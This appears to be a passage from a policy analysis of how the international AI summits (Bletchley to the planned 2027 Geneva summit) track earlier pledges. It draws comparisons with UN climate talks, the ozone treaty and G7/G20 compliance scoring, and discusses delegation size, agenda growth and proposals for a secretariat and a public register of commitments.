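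Stankovic, Hovi and Skodvin (2023), in *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance*, note that countries face growing social pressure to pledge more. A country that gives in is more likely to miss its target.

### What small delegations miss

All countries at a COP are formally equal, but a delegation of five can't follow all of the negotiations. Observers at the 2014 COP counted at least 17 meetings taking place at once. Sessions also run through the night, which is easier for large delegations because they can work in shifts.

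Carola Klöck, Christian Baatz and Nils Wendler estimate in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (UCL Open Environment, 2025) that a country needs about 15 delegates to take part properly. They base this threshold on earlier surveys and observations, and admit that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. From 2015 to 2023, 31 countries averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105, more than half of all the parties, sent 15 or fewer at least once. Many of these countries were small or poor.

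Only 16 countries sent 15 delegates or fewer to the crowded Dubai summit, compared with about 70 at some smaller COPs in the late 2010s. Some of the extra people will have been leaders' staff, who don't negotiate. Ten countries sent more than 300 delegates. Klöck and her colleagues recommend more money for poor countries' delegations and a shorter agenda. The UN's trust fund pays for only two delegates from each eligible country, or three from the poorest countries and small islands, according to Petri and Karlas.

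Delegation size could affect whether governments keep their pledges, as well as whether the process is fair. A government that couldn't attend the drafting may agree to something it lacks the staff or money to do, having had little chance to ask for help. The strong results for aid in Bernauer's study fit this explanation, though they concern which countries join agreements, not which ones carry them out.

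### Who has to sign an AI pledge

A few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, whereas every country produces greenhouse gas emissions. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A pledge that both countries' leading developers kept would cover most of the problem even if no one else signed, and far more of it than a pledge kept only by a hundred other countries.

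The calculation is also different for some AI risks. If a country with 2% of emissions ignores a climate agreement, the world loses about 2% of the benefit. If one company releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, its rivals' precautions may not help much. Wide participation therefore matters a great deal among companies able to build such a model, but much less among others.

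Wider participation can make stronger pledges possible. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because it didn't trust its competitors to pause too. A company in that position might promise more if it believed all its rivals were also bound.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was among the original signatories in Seoul, but this doesn't seem to have weakened the companies' commitments, which are still the most demanding text from any of the summits. MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, can't have weakened them because they joined nine months after the others had agreed the wording. Including the three companies has achieved little so far, since none of them has published a safety framework. Still, critics can hold Z.ai to a promise, which they can't do with DeepSeek.

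Chinese participation does not explain the Seoul failures, because only one of the six original signatories without a safety framework is Chinese. Most of the leading American developers have published frameworks, so the frameworks cover a much larger share of frontier AI than of signatories.

The United States, which has three quarters of that computing power, did not sign the Paris statement, and neither did Britain. Falkner's reasoning suggests that a group should be able to go further once its reluctant members have left. The remaining countries did not go further in Paris, where nobody reopened the finished text and they promised little that American participation would have made harder to agree.

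The New Delhi declaration brought the United States and Britain back, kept China, and added many countries that had never signed a summit text. Its signatories accounted for almost the whole problem, but the text required so little of them that its overall effect was close to zero.

The weak text probably had more to do with what each government wanted than with how many took part. The Bletchley Declaration, with only 28 countries, was also a statement of general principles, and the 25 endorsers of New Delhi's charter on access to AI took on nothing binding. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU planned to propose risk thresholds and didn't. If outside pressure did turn the "AI Safety Commons" into the "Trusted AI Commons", one or two powerful governments could have applied it, and they would be in any small group too.

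### The Oxford proposal for two tracks

A month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues suggested a compromise in their memo for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The summits would divide into two tracks:

- **Track 1** would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, the developers in their jurisdiction, their experts or their regulation. The leading AI companies would take part too, possibly as observers.
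- **Track 2** would deal with AI in the public interest. The host would invite a wider range of countries, and a steering committee of Track 1 members could propose others.

The memo names sixteen likely members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. They would choose summit hosts from among themselves two years ahead. Any political declaration would focus on Track 1. Officials would meet between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

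That last part would fill the biggest gap in the series, and it would have been useful when the Seoul deadlines passed. The group would include nearly everyone whose cooperation is needed, but that means including the United States and China, whose governments have very different ideas about AI governance. Falkner's warning about clubs of big emitters applies here as well. A smaller group would make talks easier without giving its members a new reason to accept limits.

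The list has no African or Latin American country, although Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. Switzerland, the host of the next summit, isn't on it either, so under these rules it couldn't have bid without first joining the core group. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the risk of looking exclusive and say the criteria would need regular review. Two of the memo's thirty co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place in the core track.

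In their 2026 update, written after the Paris and New Delhi summits, they renew the proposal and argue that growing public engagement shouldn't come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI. Chatham House similarly favours working out solutions in smaller settings and then scaling them up at large gatherings.

### Objections from civil society groups

Campaigners and academics were already complaining about two-tier summits before anyone formally adopted the format. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), by two directors of the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation, and two researchers from an Indian law university, describes a "participation paradox". Organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but still exclude them from setting agendas and making decisions. In New Delhi, these groups'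 sessions were part of the official programme, but the groups couldn't attend on the day the prime minister spoke to leaders and chief executives.

Their argument counts against the Oxford memo, though they weren't writing about it. They want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Under the memo's plan, companies would sit with the core governments, while campaigners would mostly be in the other track. A government writing a pledge for a company would then hear from the company, but perhaps not from anyone likely to doubt it.

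Civil society groups have also done most of the monitoring so far. If Track 1 left them out, it could lose the people most likely to notice a missing document.

Hickok and colleagues agree with the other side that the summits need a central secretariat, a predictable way of choosing hosts and a system for tracking what each summit promised. None of these requires limiting the summits to a few members. The organisers could keep the drafting group small and still publish a register of pledges that anyone could check.

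It's unclear which approach Switzerland will take. Officials have said they want the Geneva summit to be inclusive and to help establish continuity for the series, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. According to Swiss OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government's two priorities are spreading the benefits of AI and promoting its trustworthy and safe use. These resemble the subjects of the two Oxford tracks, but Switzerland hasn't said that different countries would handle each.

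### The UN's universal alternative

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a split between countries that prefer restricted cooperation and those that want a universal process. The second group got its forum on 6 and 7 July 2026, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

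The UN prepared for it with six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions and covered the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight. Tanner and colleagues reported mixed reactions at a later expert meeting. Several participants called the result a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, but others found it abstract.

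A universal forum is fairer, but the Dialogue has not yet shown that it can get promises kept. The United States sent a White House adviser and took part only at working level. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Meanwhile, the two leading powers, China and the United States, were gathering their own partners. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

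The UN's scientific panel may be more useful than the Dialogue for getting pledges kept. It has 40 members from all the UN's regions and a three-year term. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, won't recommend policies because they think this would politicise the evidence. But they plan a short report on how well different governance instruments work, and they could cover the summit pledges in it without recommending any policies.

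## Whether a changing agenda crowds out follow-through

A summit's agenda can grow, leaving less time for each subject, or a new host can replace the last host's subjects with its own. Either change could draw attention away from earlier promises. The UN climate summits have mostly had the first problem, and the AI summits have had both. But the AI summits never set aside time to review earlier promises, even when their agenda was short, so a crowded agenda only partly explains weak follow-through.

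### How the climate agenda grew

Governments at the UN climate talks adopt an agenda at the start of each session. UNFCCC's *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024), a count by the treaty's staff, found that from 1995 to 2023 the number of agenda items rose by 50% for the governing bodies, which take the decisions, and by 87% for the subsidiary bodies, which prepare them. An earlier count, UNFCCC (2023), found between 131 and 203 items at the second and larger of each year's two sessions from 2012 to 2022, with average growth of 3.4% a year.

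The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement caused part of the growth in agenda items at the climate talks, because each brought a governing body with its own agenda. Unfinished business caused more, because the draft rules that governments follow let items left over from one session go onto the next session's agenda. More items leave less time for each, so governments finish fewer of them and the next list is longer. To cope, the staff now allow six negotiations to run at once instead of four. Governments have also ordered a growing number of workshops and dialogues, which reached a record 44 in 2023.

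*What's on the Agenda?* (Allan and Bhandary, 2024) sorted every item on 218 UN climate agendas from 1995 to 2019 by subject. The range of subjects widened after 2007. Loss and damage (harm from climate change that countries can't adapt to) first appeared in 2011, and social issues such as gender in 2013. If the longer agenda had crowded out follow-through, one would expect fewer items on checking countries' reports. But items on national reporting rose from 40 in 2012 to 45 in 2019, while items on cutting emissions fell from 40 to 18.

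So the checking of reports survived, while emissions cuts lost ground as a subject. Allan and Bhandary think this is partly because the Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own targets, which leaves less to negotiate.

A count of agenda items is a crude measure, as they acknowledge. About half the entries in their database are procedural, and an item on education counts the same as one on loss and damage. A subject can also stay on the agenda without anyone dealing with it. The most frequent item on cutting emissions, which concerned ships and aircraft, appeared 38 times, although governments had held no substantive discussion of it since 2005.

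### The dispute in Bonn

In June 2025, governments could not agree on the agenda for almost two days of an eleven-day session in Bonn, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2025). The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, had proposed two new items, one on unilateral trade restrictions and one on how developed countries were carrying out their duty to provide climate finance under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement. The Bulletin reported that governments adopted the agendas without either item, based on agreed understandings that included a footnote to an existing item.

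The finance item was itself an attempt at follow-through, even though this looks like a case of new subjects delaying old work. The group wanted to ask whether rich countries were keeping a promise from 2015. The other side had a reasonable case, because finance already fills much of the agenda, and one government had complained to the UN that it took up a disproportionate share. Still, a government that is behind on a promise has an obvious reason to call a review of it a distraction, and the consensus rule lets that government keep the review off the agenda.

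Governments have discussed trimming the agenda for years. UNFCCC (2025) sets out the main options:

- Group related items under one heading.
- Keep an item off the COP's own agenda while a subsidiary body is working on it.
- Plan over several years, so that governments don't take up everything at every session.
- Cap the number of workshops and dialogues.
- Ask governments to hold back from proposing new items. They made nine such proposals for the 2023 climate summit, the most so far.

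These are modest changes, yet even grouping items met resistance. Two of the governments' submissions to the UN argued that grouping could dilute discussion. Joanna Depledge, a former member of the treaty's staff, argued in Carbon Brief's *COP experts* that many of the apparent inefficiencies come from giving every country an equal say on a subject that affects nearly everything.

A shorter formal agenda also wouldn't improve follow-through on the voluntary pledges that hosts launch, because those were never on it. Jennifer Allan told Carbon Brief that COP presidencies "have few incentives to follow up" on promises they broker, and she wants a public hub to track those promises. Thomas Hale of Oxford described a "boom-bust" cycle in which each new presidency favours announcements over delivery. Some governments and observers have suggested that presidencies set up a way to track their own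 initiatives.

Negotiated promises can also drop off the agenda, even when it is too long, as it was in the climate talks. Claudio Angelo of the Climate Observatory, a Brazilian network, pointed out that the 2023 decision to move away from fossil fuels, one of the best-known climate promises, was absent from the formal talks leading up to Belém. He blamed the consensus rule.

### The ozone treaty

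The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked because it was narrow. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have eliminated about 99% of them. Velasco and colleagues attribute this partly to the protocol's clearly defined scope.

However, the treaty's list of chemicals has grown from eight to about a hundred, including a group of gases, added in 2016, that warm the climate without harming ozone. The growth did little damage because each addition brought the same kind of duty, a schedule for cutting production and use, and governments already had a system for reporting on it. New subjects at the AI summits have usually come with a new kind of promise, such as a fund, a charter or a shared library, and each has to be checked in its own way.

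The protocol also had advantages besides its narrow scope. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes became available, a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A narrow agenda wouldn't provide any of these.

### How the G7 and G20 score

The best evidence on whether leaders keep a smaller share of their promises when they make more comes from the G7 and G20. Researchers at the University of Toronto pick a set of commitments from each summit, often around twenty, and score every member on each. A member gets +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%, so a government that partly kept every commitment would score 50%.

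On this scale, the G7 averages roughly 75% and the G20 roughly 70%. Both groups score close to their average on climate commitments. The number of commitments has varied far more than the scores. G20 leaders made about 130 commitments in London in 2009 and 529 in Hamburg in 2017, yet members scored higher on the Hamburg commitments.

That seems to count against crowding out, but the method would probably miss it. The researchers choose the twenty commitments they consider most important out of 529, which is less than 4%. If leaders neglect some promises because they have made too many, the neglected ones are likely to be among the other 509. A summit that produces hundreds of commitments may also produce easier ones. The scores are fairly good evidence that governments can keep up with their main promises however many others they make, but almost no evidence about the rest.

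### From one theme to seven

The UK focused the Bletchley summit on the safety of the most advanced AI. South Korea and the UK added innovation and inclusivity in Seoul, France organised five workstreams in Paris, and India had seven themes in New Delhi. Each change followed the host's interests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* says the four summits reflected the character of their hosts, from existential risk at Bletchley to development and inclusion in New Delhi.

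Unlike the climate talks, the AI summits have no practice of carrying unfinished items over to the next meeting. Each host writes the agenda from scratch, and an old promise returns only if the new host wants it. The table shows what happened to each main promise at the next summit.

| Promise | Next summit | What happened to it there |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: a scientific report | Seoul | An interim edition came out around the summit |
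| Bletchley: testing models before release | Seoul | Governments agreed to link their testing institutes, but gave no public account of which companies had allowed access |
| Seoul: companies' safety frameworks | Paris | No session for the companies to report; leaders "note" the commitments |
| Seoul: shared risk thresholds | Paris | A technical side event three days earlier, with no ministers among the listed speakers |
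| Paris: a public-interest AI fund and a coalition on sustainable AI | New Delhi | Themes on access and energy efficiency, but no mention of the Paris summit in the declaration |
| New Delhi: companies' findings on how people use AI | Geneva, June 2027 | Due by then; the hosts have announced no review |

The people who made these promises do not seem to have had to report on any of them in the main programme of the next summit. The scientific report came closest to this, because the promise was only to publish it.

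Follow-through lapsed before the agenda expanded. Seoul had only three themes and Britain co-hosted it, so the subject and one of the hosts carried over from Bletchley, yet governments still did not say who had tested what. The short gap of six months is a fair excuse for that, but it does not apply to Paris, where the programme had room for the frameworks even with five workstreams.

The scientific report is the one promise that has survived every change of host, and it didn't depend on any host's agenda.

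### How narrow the series should be

In *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the research organisation GovAI before the Paris summit, Velasco argued that the summits should focus mainly on advanced AI and work closely with the governments' testing institutes. Velasco, also the lead author of the Oxford memo on the series, argued that ministers and chief executives can't engage seriously with several workstreams at one event, so they will either skim all of them or neglect some. They also have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other meetings on AI to attend. Promises on unrelated subjects would pile up from summit to summit and become hard to track.

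The last point has held up well. After four summits, anyone checking every promise would need to know about model testing, data centre emissions, court software and tests in under-represented languages. Velasco conceded that a wide agenda brings in important subjects and encourages people to see how they connect. Velasco also proposed working groups that would continue from one summit to the next, which would help follow-through whether or not the agenda shrank.

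Chatham House, which favours smaller meetings, said more bluntly that the New Delhi summit had "too many agendas". It said some work would be better done elsewhere, including efforts to agree on technical standards and on "red lines" for unacceptable risks such as bioterrorism.

Small expert meetings have already worked on one of the summits' promises, the one on risk thresholds, but gave ministers no proposal to adopt. Experts can prepare a proposal, but ministers must be expecting it and have time on the programme to decide. Chatham House accepts that many efforts will fail without the United States and China, and either country might ignore a small group it didn't join.

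Hosts usually defend the wider agenda by pointing to who benefits from AI. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said Switzerland supported India's focus on people, progress and the planet, and spoke of progress for everyone rather than "just a few" (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). A more practical argument is that a summit only about safety would lose most countries. No host seems to have said this publicly, though Velasco and colleagues warn, more mildly, that a narrow agenda could look too focused on what might go wrong.

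Attendance records can't show whether a safety summit would draw fewer countries than one with a broader agenda. Far more countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than signed at Bletchley, but Britain had kept its guest list short, and no host has held a safety summit open to every country. Countries that care mostly about access to AI would probably send someone junior to such a summit, but that person could still hear a report on earlier commitments.

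### Staff, shared hosting and meetings between summits

The Oxford memo contains the most detailed plan for making the series remember what it promised. Velasco and colleagues compare three ways to staff it:

- The host does nearly everything with a small team, as in the G7. This is cheap and flexible, but records get lost.
- A small core of staff stays on from summit to summit and works beside a team that the host appoints.
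- An independent secretariat runs the series permanently. This gives the strongest continuity and a central body to track promises, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and trust whichever organisation housed it. China, for instance, is not a member of the OECD.

They prefer the second, which they expect to provide "modest" institutional memory. They also want the previous, current and next hosts to work together in a "troika", as the G20 does, and to follow a shared multi-year plan.

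The memo's meetings between summits would help follow-through the most, because they are the only part of the plan that requires anyone to report. The troika would help less, because each host keeps the final say over what its summit produces and could leave out old promises to avoid embarrassing its guests.

The series has already tried a loose form of shared hosting, with disappointing results. Britain co-hosted Seoul and then refused to sign the statement in Paris. India co-chaired Paris and a year later hosted a summit whose declaration didn't mention Paris. In the climate talks, a troika of successive COP hosts, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Brazil, pressed for stronger national plans, but almost every country missed the February 2025 deadline. Overlapping hosts can pass on contacts and experience, but they can't make the next government share their priorities.

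Velasco and colleagues warn that heads of government may lose interest if more structure keeps them from shaping their own summit. That is a real risk with a permanent secretariat, but much less of one with a list of past promises, which a host could publish without giving up any control over the summit's theme.

According to Global Network Initiative, participants in a May 2026 workshop co-hosted by Swiss officials wanted a public register in which every commitment has a named owner and a date, reviews halfway between summits, and some independent monitoring. They discussed copying the traffic-light ratings that some people use to track countries' promises in the UN's human rights reviews. One group suggested that nobody should get a summit session without naming an owner and a review process for whatever the session promises.

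Outsiders may build the register first. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future summit commitments. The organisation has good contacts for this, but it would be assessing some of the large AI companies that founded it. That conflict of interest matters a good deal for judging a document's quality, though little for checking whether it came out on time.

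### The plans for Geneva

The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-chair the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*. The Swiss government has replaced India's seven themes with two priorities, but this may not have narrowed the agenda much, because nearly everything on India's list would fit under the first Swiss priority, spreading the benefits of AI.

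Switzerland has not announced a review of earlier pledges. The Federal Council did not mention one when it set the summit's direction in August 2026, and neither did Swiss OFCOM on its summit page. The government says it wants new partnerships and initiatives to have a lasting effect.

Swiss officials have at least spoken about continuity. Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. According to Global Network Initiative, officials at the May workshop were considering how to make the series more permanent. But a host can build on earlier outcomes without checking whether commitments were kept, as the leaders in Paris did when they praised Bletchley and Seoul.

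GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, gathered to inform the Swiss government's plans. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and some wanted Geneva to offer "proof of implementation". The consultation's organisers recommended a limited number of practical deliverables with a credible follow-up mechanism.

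The advice is good, but the same consultation shows that it is hard to follow. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace list six priority areas, from AI literacy to computing power for regulated industries, and their follow-up mechanism covers only what Geneva itself produces. Somebody would still need to follow up on the promises made in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

Switzerland has time to add a review of earlier promises. It could hold the review at one of its Road to Geneva events, a preparatory series open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The results could then be presented on the second day of the summit. Such a session would cost almost nothing compared with the roughly 6 million Swiss francs that the government expects to spend on the summit itself.

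This would be politically awkward for the hosts, who would have to name companies and governments they had just invited. Some of those companies might also be sponsoring the summit. The Swiss Federal Council has said that sponsors' money won't influence the official agenda, and a session to identify the companies that still have no safety framework would be a good test of that.
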